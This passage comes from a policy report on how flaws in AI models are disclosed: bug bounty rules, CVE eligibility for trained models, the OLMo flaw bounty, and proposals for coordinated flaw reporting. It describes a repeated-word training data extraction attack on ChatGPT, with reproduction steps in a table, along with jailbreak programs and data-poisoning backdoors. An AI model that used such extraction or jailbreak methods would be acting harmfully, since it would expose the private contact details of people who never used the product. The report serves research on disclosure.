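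OpenAI's argument that model issues lack a discrete fix is partly right for these cases. OpenAI could hardly have removed the memorized text from GPT-3.5 within 90 days. But its filters for repetitive prompts and its restriction on logit bias were discrete changes, and each followed a specific report. A rule that excludes findings without a complete fix would reject reports that let a company make an attack more expensive.

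### The problem with excluding public data

Google's rule excluded public text, which seems sensible. An attacker who extracts a public web page from a model learns nothing that a search engine couldn't show. A company that paid for such findings would also have to pay for every recited software license, and the rule spared Google's staff from dealing with those reports.

Outsiders can usually prove memorization only for text that is public. Nasr and colleagues confirmed that ChatGPT's output was training data by finding the same words in public collections. If the model had output a private document, they would have had no public copy to compare it with and would have had to treat it as possibly invented. Outsiders therefore have trouble proving the leaks that Google's 2023 rule covered, because solid evidence tends to exist only for findings that the rule excluded.

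hCaptcha, a company whose tests distinguish people from bots, has described a similar difficulty with a different sort of leak. It suspected that error output from Google's Gemini API might contain another user's prompt and reported it. Google could not reproduce the behavior and eventually concluded that the text might be a hallucination. hCaptcha accepted that this was possible, but pointed out that Google should be able to check whether any user had sent such a long and distinctive prompt. Only the company holds the records that could settle the question, so it makes little sense to demand that proof from the finder.

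An attack that makes a model recite public web pages would probably also make it recite any private documents it had memorized. Generally, only the developer knows whether the training data included private documents. A company that trained only on public text could reasonably give a report of such an attack a low priority, as Microsoft's ratings do, and still record it.

Public text can later be taken down. The 2023 attack could recover contact details that their owners had since removed from the web, and a rule based only on whether the text was once public leaves out the harm this could do to those people.

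### People who are not users

Several of the rules define harm in terms of users. OpenAI's safety bounty requires a direct path to user harm. Red Hat's ratings refer to "other users' data". Google's current program covers leaks of information without the user's approval. This wording works well for ordinary software, where the data at risk usually belongs to people with accounts.

A test based on harm to users works badly for training data. Somebody whose email address a model memorized from a web page may never have used the product. Nothing suggests that the people whose contact details the 2023 attack recovered were OpenAI's customers, so a strict reader could conclude that the leak harmed no user. Microsoft avoids this problem because its ratings depend on how sensitive the data is, not whether its subject has an account. The people in the data also can't report the flaw themselves, since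 they would have to know what a model outputs about them to strangers.

People who find such flaws can report them through Google's feedback function, OpenAI's form and research address, or Anthropic's separate email address. These channels are weaker than a bounty, mostly because the company promises less. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a potential vulnerability within three business days and to keep the finder informed, but it makes no such promise for the model issues it asks people to email.

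Publication terms also differ by company. Google requires reasonable notice before publication if the finder wants a reward, but says "we buy bugs, not silence". OpenAI asks finders to keep details confidential until it authorizes their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. Anthropic asks finders to wait for written confirmation before publishing and sets no time limit, although it gives other vendors a deadline for bugs it finds in their products. Participants in Anthropic's Model Safety program sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

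It is unclear whether these terms would bind someone who reports an out-of-scope finding. Under Anthropic's policy, a researcher who extracts a book could argue that the finding isn't a vulnerability, so the publication rule doesn't apply. But the same argument would weaken their claim to the safe harbor, which protects people who research and disclose vulnerabilities under the policy. OpenAI avoids that uncertainty by naming model issues in its safe harbor.

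OpenAI's testing rules would still have made the 2023 research on the repeated-word attack difficult. They prohibit finders from accessing other people's data and, if a flaw exposes such data, require them to stop testing, report at once and delete every copy. On a strict reading, the researchers would have had to stop at the first real phone number. They could have reported that a leak was possible, but not measured how often it happened or shown that the recovered passages were still in a related model.

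## The dispute over CVE entries for trained models

A CVE ID gives a flaw one public name, so that security scanners, advisories and lists of patches can all refer to the same thing. Companies disagree about whether flaws in trained models should get CVE IDs. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software for running models on them, argues that IDs should almost always go to flaws in the software around a model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, wants the CVE Program to cover more of the risks in AI. Nobody appears to have assigned an ID to the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT, although the program's rules would probably allow one.

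### Three precedents

The closest precedent is CVE-2019-20634. Proofpoint's email filter put its classifier's scores for each message in the message's headers. Researchers collected these scores, trained a copy of the classifier on them and used the copy to work out which emails would score well. The record lists a product, Proofpoint Email Protection, as affected, and its description includes no remedy. Proofpoint could have made the attack much harder by hiding the scores, without changing the classifier. In 2024, OpenAI and Google similarly restricted their APIs instead of retraining their models.

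CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, publishes notes under its own numbers that can cover a whole class of systems. Its 2020 note covers classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. Anyone who can choose such a classifier's input can cause a wrong answer, for example by altering a few pixels of a photograph. CERT/CC treated this as a flaw in the algorithm and named no product. It knew of no specific practical solution and recommended only general defenses.

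Its 2025 note covers two jailbreaks that worked on many chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The note lists the affected services but includes nothing for users to install, because any fix depends on changes the companies make on their own servers.

Neither note would fit easily into the CVE list. A CVE record must name at least one affected product, and the 2020 note names none. The 2025 note names several, so somebody would have to decide whether a jailbreak that works on many chatbots is one vulnerability or many.

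### What can receive a CVE ID

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026. Under their definition, a product has a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit a weakness in it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A second clause refers to "conditions or behaviors" that allow somebody to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". It isn't clear whether this clause restates the first or widens it. If it widens it, a model's behavior could count as a vulnerability even if nobody can identify a faulty component.

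CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, decide whether a particular flaw meets the definition. Most are software companies that issue IDs for their own products. The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) put their number at 480 and counted 46,959 records published in the previous year. The rules bind them to different degrees: a CNA must follow some, should follow others, and may use others at its discretion. These matter most for trained models:

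| Rule | Force | Likely effect on a flaw in a trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A CNA can't decide solely on the type of technology, such as AI or machine learning | Must | A CNA can't refuse an ID just because the product is a model |
| A CNA assigns IDs whether or not a fix exists | Should | Memorized text can qualify even if only retraining would remove it |
| Other CNAs accept a supplier's judgment that its product has a vulnerability | Should | Favors an ID for any flaw that the developer has confirmed |
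| Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique is not a vulnerability, with some exceptions | Should | Excludes many jailbreaks and gaps in filters |
| A product that somebody has modified to be malicious can be a vulnerability | May | Covers a model with a deliberate backdoor |
| Products that don't share vulnerable code get separate IDs | Should | Separately trained models get separate IDs |
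| A CNA that can't reach a clear decision assigns an ID | Should | Favors an ID in doubtful cases |

On a plain reading, the repeated-word attack meets the definition. OpenAI sold gpt-3.5-turbo as a product, an attacker could exploit it, and the attack exposed people's contact details. Running only on OpenAI's servers doesn't disqualify the model, because CVE records have a tag for products that exist only as hosted services.

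The case for a CVE entry is weakest on confidentiality. The text had been on the public web, so a CNA could decide that the model revealed nothing confidential, but some people may have taken their details down since then. OpenAI also called verbatim output of training text a bug that it wanted to drive to zero, which suggests at least an implicit policy against it.

Dropbox's 2024 findings have a stronger claim to a CVE ID in one respect, because OpenAI confirmed them as vulnerabilities and other CNAs should normally accept that. Their claim is weaker in that the gap in the filter for repeated tokens probably wouldn't qualify, since such a filter is an imperfect detection technique. An ID would have to describe the memorized text that leaked through. The CNA could issue a new ID or, if the 2023 attack had received one, reuse that. The rules allow either when an incomplete fix leaves a product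 insecure.

### Who decides when the developer declines

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier's own, gets the first chance to assign an ID. OpenAI is the CNA for its own products and published its policy on 20 November 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). It will generally assign IDs for vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but generally not for "server-side issues". The policy also excludes model safety problems involving "behavior or content", such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. Training data extraction isn't among the policy's examples, but the list is open-ended.

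The ChatGPT attack would most likely not qualify for a CVE entry anyway, because OpenAI ran the model and the filters on its own servers. A memorization flaw in OpenAI's gpt-oss models would be a harder case, because anyone can download their weights and users would have to replace their copies. OpenAI could still argue that reciting memorized text is model behavior rather than a vulnerability.

Other large companies do issue CVEs for flaws in hosted products. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) describe "no action" CVEs, which Microsoft introduced in June 2024 and Google later adopted. These record flaws in cloud services that may pose a risk even though customers have nothing to install. A CVE for a flaw in a hosted model would be a similar record.

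OpenAI's policy doesn't let it block a CVE ID. If a flaw is already public and the supplier has announced in advance that it won't assign an ID, the decision passes to a Root, an organization that supervises a group of CNAs. The same happens if the supplier declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours. If the Root decides the flaw is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

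Finders have less power during an embargo. If the supplier denies that an unpublished flaw is a vulnerability, the finder has to go through the program's dispute process. If the supplier agrees that it is a vulnerability but declines to assign an ID, the finder can ask a CNA of last resort. If the current rules had applied then, Dropbox could have taken the second route after OpenAI confirmed its findings, and could have had an ID ready when it published in March 2024.

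### NVIDIA's argument

The most detailed argument against IDs for models is NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It starts from the observation that a model is a file of numbers, which does nothing until a framework loads it and an application passes it requests. NVIDIA then sorts proposed model CVEs into three groups:

- **Flaws in the application or framework**, such as careless handling of user sessions. These deserve IDs, which should name the software.
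- **Supply-chain problems**, such as tampered weights or poisoned datasets. Checks on where files come from are a better way to track these.
- **Statistical behaviors**, such as memorization, bias and weakness to adversarial inputs. NVIDIA argues that these don't meet the CVE definition, and that application developers have to design around them.

NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time by sending queries through a badly written website. The database answers each query as designed, and the flaw is in the website. On this view, a model that reproduces training text is also working as designed, and any CVE ID should be assigned to the application that failed to control access or notice the attack.

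The comparison works well for some attacks. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a framework opens the file. Converting the file to a safer format removes the danger without changing the weights, so the fault lies in the format or the framework. NVIDIA also attributes the theft of weights to unrestricted queries and overly detailed outputs. That fits the 2024 recovery of OpenAI's final layer, where the remedy was to change the API.

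The comparison works less well for memorization. A website's developer knows which database tables are private and can restrict access to them. A company building a product on another developer's model doesn't know what the model has memorized, and the weights have no separate tables to restrict. Usually only the model's developer has the training data needed to check whether an answer was memorized.

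NVIDIA's proposed remedies also undercut its argument a little. For leaks of training data, it recommends differential privacy or query monitoring "at the system level". Query monitoring does happen at that level, but a developer can apply differential privacy only during training, which produces a different set of weights. This suggests that the weakness is in the weights.

NVIDIA's commercial interests don't obviously explain its position, because it supplies frameworks as well as models, and under its approach flaws in those frameworks would still get CVE IDs. Keller's *No CVE, no problem*, a post for the security company Zafran, cites recent flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, a program that serves models, as examples of AI bugs that received ordinary CVE entries and patches.

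### The exception for backdoors

NVIDIA accepts that one kind of model-level flaw may deserve a CVE ID. An attacker can add malicious examples to the training data so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a hidden trigger. An image classifier might mislabel any picture that contains a particular mark. NVIDIA calls the resulting weights "a discrete, trackable artifact", although it thinks supply-chain checks will often handle the problem better.

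This exception narrows the dispute. If a backdoored set of weights can have an ID, then weights can be an affected product, and NVIDIA can't object to an ID for memorization merely because a model is a file of numbers. Its objection has to be that memorization is normal and widespread, while a backdoor is neither. NVIDIA proposes two questions that test exactly this:

1. Did the model fail at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
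2. Is the problem unique to this model, so that an ID would help users identify and fix it instead of restating a weakness that all models share?

NVIDIA expects the answer to both to be no in almost all cases.

### The two questions applied to ChatGPT

Whether gpt-3.5-turbo malfunctioned depends on what it was for. If its function was to predict the next token, it worked correctly when it recited a web page. But OpenAI sold it as an assistant, and it failed at that task when it was told to repeat "poem" and instead wrote out a stranger's phone number.

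OpenAI's training also probably made the model withhold such text. When prompted with random snippets, the model output far less memorized text than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did, and the repeated-word prompt got around this restraint. OpenAI hasn't published what it trained the model to withhold, so the restraint may have been a side effect of teaching it to chat. Even so, the answer to the first question is more likely yes than no.

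Nasr and colleagues called their training data extraction attack specific to gpt-3.5-turbo, and that model did leak far more training text than others once it diverged from its usual chat responses. A CVE ID naming gpt-3.5-turbo would have alerted customers to a weakness that not every model shared to the same degree.

Dropbox's results, however, suggest that the flaw is shared across models, because its attack also worked on GPT-4 and, by its account, on other companies' models. If repeated phrases disrupt most language models, and most also memorize some training data, a CVE ID for one model would look like an entry for the whole class.

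Both sets of results can be right, because one concerns how common the weakness is and the other how badly a particular model leaks. But nobody has set a level of leakage above which a model counts as defective. Any threshold would depend on the attack used to measure leakage, since different attacks on GPT-3.5 gave very different leakage rates.

The second question is also whether an ID would help users fix the problem. People chatting with ChatGPT could only wait for OpenAI to act, but companies that used the API could reject repetitive prompts, check the model's answers or switch models. An ID would therefore have had modest practical value, mostly for business customers.

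A CVE ID for gpt-3.5-turbo was defensible under NVIDIA's own test in November 2023, though less so after Dropbox's report. An ID for memorization in language models generally would fail that test.

The test is also stricter than the CVE rules, which don't require a flaw to be unique. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, occur in many products, and each instance gets its own CVE ID. The general type has an entry in a different catalog, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which a CVE record should cite. Following that pattern, memorization would be a CWE entry and the leak from gpt-3.5-turbo would be a CVE entry.

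NVIDIA could reply that a careful programmer can avoid buffer overflows altogether, while every large language model memorizes some of its training data, so giving each model a CVE ID would be uninformative. This is a good reply for ordinary levels of memorization, but not for a model that leaks far more than similar models.

### The case for public identifiers

People who want identifiers for AI flaws mostly point to the problems caused by not having them. Keller points out that findings end up scattered across blogs, code repositories and individual advisories, where suppliers use different labels for the same problem. Security teams then can't easily compare severity or remove duplicates, and their scanners have no identifier to search for.

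A CVE ID for the ChatGPT leak could have linked the 2023 paper to similar output that Dropbox had already published and described as hallucination. OpenAI's customers could have learned from a CVE record for the weight-recovery flaw why logit bias had changed.

The CVE Program makes a similar argument for its rule that CNAs should err on the side of assigning an ID in doubtful cases. It says an ID lets people identify and discuss a "Vulnerability-like" issue even if they don't yet agree about what it is. If a consensus about such an issue develops, the program must consider changing its rules.

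One alternative is a separate catalog, such as the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which has its own taxonomy. As Keller describes it, the taxonomy covers AI failures at different stages of development. Such a catalog can describe a weakness in training data or weights without having to satisfy the CVE definition, so it suits flaws that affect many models at once. However, companies have built their scanners and patching routines around CVE IDs and may never check another list.

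Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues for extending the existing system for disclosing vulnerabilities, because the company expects new standards to gain acceptance fastest if they use infrastructure that everybody already has. The paper also argues that an attack on an AI model may go unnoticed for a long time, because AI models are probabilistic and ordinary security tools assume software follows fixed rules. The attacks it lists include some that reconstruct sensitive training data from a model's outputs.

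The specific gap that Palo Alto Networks identifies is narrower than its overall argument. It objects that the CVE Program leaves out harmful artifacts such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets, but it doesn't separately argue for IDs for ordinary memorization. NVIDIA also makes an exception for backdoored models, so the two companies disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest.

The complaint also seems overstated. The current rules let a CNA treat a product with a backdoor as a vulnerability, and their revision history lists no change to that provision since May 2024. But Palo Alto Networks could reasonably ask for a firmer rule, because a CNA may choose not to apply the provision, and a poisoned dataset may fall outside the rules if it isn't a product.

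CVE IDs would probably be most useful for open-weight models, which have received less attention in this dispute than ChatGPT. Anyone running a downloaded copy has to replace it themselves, so they need to know which version has the flaw. The CVE rules encourage disclosure and an ID when somebody other than the supplier has to act or assess the risk. Under the same rules, products that share the same vulnerable code get a single ID. If a CNA applied that rule to weights, one ID could cover a flawed model and all the customized versions that still have the flaw.

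Few CVE records so far concern AI. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The system marked roughly 2,000 of them (about 1.57%) as relevant to AI. About two thirds of those concerned traditional vulnerabilities, and the remaining 670 or so concerned attacks aimed at AI itself. These counts are approximate because an automated classifier makes mistakes. A record about an attack on AI can also name an application as the affected product, so the number that concern trained weights is probably much smaller.

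### The working group and its playbook

On 30 August 2023, the day the ChatGPT researchers sent their draft to OpenAI, speakers from NVIDIA and Microsoft briefed the CVE Board, which governs the program. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2023) summarize a discussion that divided an AI product into application, framework and model layers. According to the notes, most attacks can be stopped at the application layer. The board cited the Proofpoint ID as an example of a CVE in this area. It also recognized that CNAs might not know they could already request IDs for machine learning flaws, and planned to add examples to the rules. The current rules mention machine learning as a type of technology but contain no such examples.

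The program formed an AI Working Group in August 2024. By December it had 30 members and had written a survey to find out what people considered "CVE-able". One board member warned that outside organizations might define the scope if the program didn't do so soon.

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 8 January show the group drafting a document for the board, which would then guide CNAs. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) from two weeks later show that the group had "surprisingly mixed results" from its survey and was still working out how to distinguish a model from a system, an architecture and a set of parameters. Disagreement is not very surprising, since NVIDIA's argument depends on where the model ends and the system begins.

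The document became a playbook for deciding which AI flaws get CVE IDs, and it took longer than planned. At the end of April, the CVE Program (2025) expected to review a first draft on 12 May, along with a proposal to tag AI-related records. Later *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) give 7 July as the expected date for the draft.

The group presented its draft to the board on 1 October 2025. According to that day's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the playbook is for organizations that release products with AI in them. It concentrates on prompt injection and on deserialization bugs, which let a model file run code when a framework loads it. The group emphasized that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position but allows for exceptions. The minutes don't mention memorized training data.

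The board hadn't decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and it wanted clearer guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit. A CNA would need that distinction to handle a case like ChatGPT's, where prompting the model to repeat a word is an exploit and memorization is a weakness, but it is unclear whether the two together make a vulnerability in one product.

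According to Keller's second-hand account, the group suggested early on that a prompt injection that merely gets past a detector should generally not receive an ID, while one that causes a familiar kind of security failure, such as exposing personal data, can. If a CNA applied the same reasoning to training data extraction, the personal details in ChatGPT's output would count in favor of an ID, and the recited novels would not.

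The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook. The summaries of its workshop for CNAs, held three weeks after the October presentation, don't mention it. The August 2026 rules list six companion documents that CNAs may need to consult, none of them about AI. CNAs therefore seem to be deciding these cases from the general rules and their own judgment. A Root could set additional rules on models for the CNAs it supervises, if the organization above it approves them and they don't conflict with the main rules.

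### The program's 2026 work with AI companies

In 2026, the CVE Program has focused mainly on flaws that AI finds in other software. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, an undated document, describes a six-month trial in which leading AI companies can issue IDs for vulnerabilities their systems discover. The program created the trial because these companies may find flaws faster than existing procedures can handle.

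The document describes the pilot as focusing AI-enabled research on "frontier labs' products and applications", which could mean flaws in the AI companies' own models. The detailed requirements suggest it means flaws that AI tools find in other suppliers' software. Participants must have humans check their findings, identify the affected product by a repository or download, and notify its supplier before publishing. They also can't assign an ID to a flaw in a product whose supplier is a CNA. OpenAI is a CNA, so another AI company that found a flaw in ChatGPT couldn't use the pilot to give it an ID.

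The forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July had the same focus. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for it. Its subject was AI-enabled vulnerability discovery, and participants mostly discussed the growing number of reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Some participants mentioned risks in AI systems themselves in survey comments, listing prompt attacks and data leakage among the new problems they were seeing.

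## Flaw reports for models: the 2024 OLMo program and the proposals of 2025

A flaw report describes unwanted behavior in an AI system, whether or not the behavior meets a definition of security vulnerability. The format suits findings like training data extraction. Bug bounties often exclude such findings, and the CVE Program has published no specific guidance on them. Organizers tried flaw reports on OLMo, a language model, in August 2024. In March 2025, researchers proposed a standard form, legal protection for people who submit it, and a center to send each report to every affected developer.

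### A bounty for contradicting the documentation

The 2024 trial took place at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, and tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper by members of the panel that judged the reports, describes the event. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

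The organizers defined a flaw as any unexpected behavior outside the model's declared intent and scope. To declare these, OLMo's safety team wrote a new model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The team deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious. According to the card, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, and WildGuard, a second model that screened prompts and answers, prevented harmful uses.

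A report had to meet three criteria:

- **Significance:** the problem matters.
- **Evidence:** the data support the claim.
- **Consistency:** the behavior violates the documentation.

The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't submit only the attempts in which OLMo had failed. The panel came from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organization. It checked each report quickly and gave a full review only to those that passed.

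Most reports failed the quick check, usually because the participant had shown one example of a failure already known to be possible. A single bad answer shows that a model can fail, but not how often or on what kinds of prompt. The panel wanted evidence of a pattern, such as a whole class of harmful prompts that WildGuard missed.

This frustrated people used to ordinary bug bounties, where one working exploit is enough. On the first day, the panel started paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then sent in so many individual jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying $50 for them that evening. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected his single prompts, and again when it ended the $50 payments, but he went on to produce systematic evidence and earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues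 believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

Some problems came from planning the event in three months with four separate pieces of software. Participants had no tool for labeling answers as safe or unsafe, which the panel considered the most useful missing feature. They also couldn't see which reports had succeeded, so the panel spent much of its time explaining what a good report looked like.

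The panel had also misunderstood its own system. When WildGuard flagged a prompt, the software prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, rather than inserting a refusal itself. OLMo could fail to follow that instruction, which made jailbreaks easier than the panel had expected. Many reports resulted from this setup rather than from a weakness in either model's weights. The participants couldn't have known this, because nobody had told them how the two models were connected.

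### Resolving a report by changing the documentation

A participant with a background in policy research got OLMo to give legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. According to its model card, OLMo supported all common uses, which implicitly included legal advice. The panel accepted the report and amended the card to exclude legal advice, leaving the model unchanged.

This resolved the report, because the card and the model no longer contradicted each other. The change could help a company considering building a legal product on OLMo. McGregor and colleagues also say that, at least among responsible users, it substantially reduces the likelihood of harm like that in two incidents where lawyers filed invented case law. They give no evidence that users read the card. The Allen Institute's other documentation had already ruled out legal advice, but the participants hadn't been shown it.

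Amending the documentation works best when the people at risk read it, so it would be a poor response to memorization. If a developer wrote in the model card that its model may reproduce training text, an extraction attack would no longer contradict the card, and a strict panel could reject the report. Companies using the model would be warned and could add an output filter, but the warning would not help a person whose phone number the model outputs and who has never heard of the card.

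McGregor and colleagues also discuss allowlisting, in which a developer names the uses it supports and treats all others as unsupported. They expect the best approach to combine this with the usual practice of excluding uses that prove unsafe.

### The 2025 proposal

The 2025 proposal appeared in a paper called *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by 34 authors with affiliations at 24 organizations. Some of them had helped find the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT, according to a Wired extract on the page MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Two of the authors summarize the proposal in a blog post by Longpre and Appel (2025), *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. It has three parts:

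1. Finders submit a standard flaw report.
2. Developers run disclosure programs that accept safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security flaws. They promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow the rules. Finders can report anonymously and stay in contact while the developer reproduces and mitigates the flaw, which an ordinary email address doesn't allow.
3. A Disclosure Coordination Center receives reports and sends them to everyone who may need to act, including developers, data providers, hosting services and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it sets a publication date and handles requests for more time.

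The center is meant for flaws that several models share. Until now, finders have decided for themselves whom to tell. The researchers who extracted books notified four companies at once, while Dropbox's post on repeated phrases mentions a private report to OpenAI only.

The proposed report identifies the system and gives timestamps, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help the developer set priorities. If the flaw concerns a model's output, the report should also include how often the bad output appears.

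Several of the same people then built a working form, which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *FLARE-AI*. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. The other two answers determine which further fields appear.

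Longpre and colleagues also compared 12 existing reporting schemes. The number of fields ranged from 7 on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on a form run by MITRE, a nonprofit that works on the CVE Program. Developers told them they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the person reporting the flaw accessed it. Most forms had a field only for the model's name, or left the other details to free text.

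### The ChatGPT finding as a flaw report

The table shows a flaw report for the 2023 repeated-word attack, with fields from the 2025 proposal and FLARE-AI. The last column compares these fields with those on a typical software vulnerability form.

| Field | Entry | On a typical vulnerability form? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | gpt-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's API | Product and version, but often not the means of access |
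| Dates | Noticed on 11 July 2023, recognized as training text on 31 July | Usually |
| Description | Told to repeat one word forever, the model diverges and outputs memorized text, including contact details | Yes |
| Steps to reproduce | Send the prompt many times with different words, discard the repetitions, and search the rest for 50-token matches in public text | Yes |
| Frequency | Personal information in 16.9% of 15,000 texts produced by the attack | No |
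| Policy violated | An implicit one, that an assistant should not give out strangers' contact details | No |
| Harm so far | None known | Sometimes |
| Possible misuse | Collecting people's contact details | Yes |
| People affected | People named in the training text, whether or not they use ChatGPT | No |
| Other systems | Every open model tested output memorized text, but the prompt worked on no other production model tested | Rarely |
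| Publication | Planned for late November 2023, with similar transcripts online since early August | Rarely |

The frequency field is the biggest addition. A rate of 16.9% measured on 15,000 texts has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so OpenAI could have rerun the attack after a fix and seen whether the rate had really fallen. But the rate means little without the prompts and the definition of personal information, because the yield depended heavily on the repeated word and a later count with a narrower definition gave a lower rate.

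The policy field lets a finder report a problem without first proving that it breached confidentiality. It also shifts the dispute to whether the policy exists, since OpenAI could have denied having one. The field for people affected can include people who never used the product, whom several bounty rules leave out.

Only two of the 12 schemes, CERT's and Google's, include a question about whether a flaw is already public or soon will be. In this case, OpenAI would have learned from the answer that the embargo couldn't keep the prompt secret.

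The entry for other systems could have done some harm if a center had sent the report to every developer. The researchers wrote there that the prompt had worked on no other production model, and a busy developer might have stopped reading at that point, although other companies' models turned out to diverge too. It would be safer to send each developer the test script and ask it to report its own result.

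Training data extraction creates another difficulty, because the best evidence is the leaked text itself. Sending a dozen organizations a report that includes strangers' phone numbers would spread the private information it is meant to protect. FLARE-AI's design includes automatic scanning for personal information in free text, and it gives developers the full technical details but incident databases only public information. A simpler solution is to send the prompts without the leaked text, since the developer can generate the output again.

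### What a standard form can't standardize

FLARE-AI's paper includes a completed sample report on the 2024 recovery of the final layers of OpenAI models. The sample is meant to show the file format, but it also shows how a complete report can mislead. It classifies the finding as having caused real-world harm, although the original researchers saw no immediate practical consequences. It names GPT-3.5 Turbo as the affected system, but the layers it describes came from ada and babbage. It lists OpenAI and a general flaw database as recipients but not Google, whose API had the same weakness.

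Severity is even harder to standardize. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a 15-field record for AI vulnerabilities. The record adds details that software records lack, such as the source of the training data, but outsiders often can't supply them for a commercial model. The paper scores its example, a membership inference attack, 9.0 out of 10, or Critical, while Microsoft rates such attacks Moderate at most. Two developers could therefore reasonably give the same report very different priorities.

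### Legal risk and safe harbors

People who look for these flaws often have to break a company's rules. In 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection and Midjourney often prohibited research into their models' weaknesses, according to Goldman's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*. Some researchers fear that a company will close their accounts or threaten legal action. Even testing a fix can be risky, as ChatGPT's warning about requests to repeat a word showed.

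In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Under the proposal, companies would promise a legal safe harbor, which protects good-faith researchers from some liability for breaking a company's terms of service, and a technical safe harbor, which protects them from losing their accounts. Extraction research needs the technical safe harbor too, because a researcher who sends thousands of strange prompts looks much like an attacker and can't finish the work without an account.

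By 2026, several partial protections existed. The U.S. Department of Justice had said in 2022 that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, as CyberScoop reports. But this policy covers only criminal charges, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account. It also covers only "security research", and someone who tests whether a model is biased or recites novels may not qualify. IBM's policy (2025) similarly covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". OpenAI's safe harbor explicitly includes model issues, which makes it more useful for this kind of work.

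The broadest text is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, published on 20 January by HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies. CyberScoop describes it as covering AI safety and unintended behavior as well as conventional security. Companies choose whether to adopt the framework, so it doesn't protect researchers who test the models of companies that haven't.

A safe harbor also can't resolve every legal question about leaked training data. The law is unclear about what counts as a reportable data breach, and HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* says only that a comprehensive authorization "may" help distinguish research from a breach. OpenAI can promise not to sue, but it can't make that promise for a privacy regulator, a publisher or a person whose address the researcher extracted. Researchers can reduce their legal risk by keeping as little data as possible, but this can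 limit their research, as Carlini and colleagues found when they needed data they had deleted for a later test.

Confidentiality terms can also undo the protection. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for biological and chemical jailbreaks require non-disclosure agreements. These agreements don't clearly allow a participant to report a jailbreak to a second company whose model has the same weakness, which a coordination center would need to do.

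### Who has adopted the proposals

No major developer appears to have adopted the 2025 report as its standard form. FLARE-AI opened on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration. It can prepare a report for many recipients but delivers only to the few organizations that have agreed to receive them, according to its builders' post, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that FLARE-AI sends reports into the coordination process of CERT/CC, which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that doesn't commit them to act on the reports they receive.

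Anthropic has come closest to the proposal, though only for one kind of flaw. Its program covers jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from Claude Fable 5. The program pays nothing, but anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Finders can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to outside pressure, after the U.S. government reportedly had access to the model suspended within days of its launch.

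Some reports get almost no response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply. The essay suggests that companies may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. If so, a better reporting form won't do much to get companies to respond.

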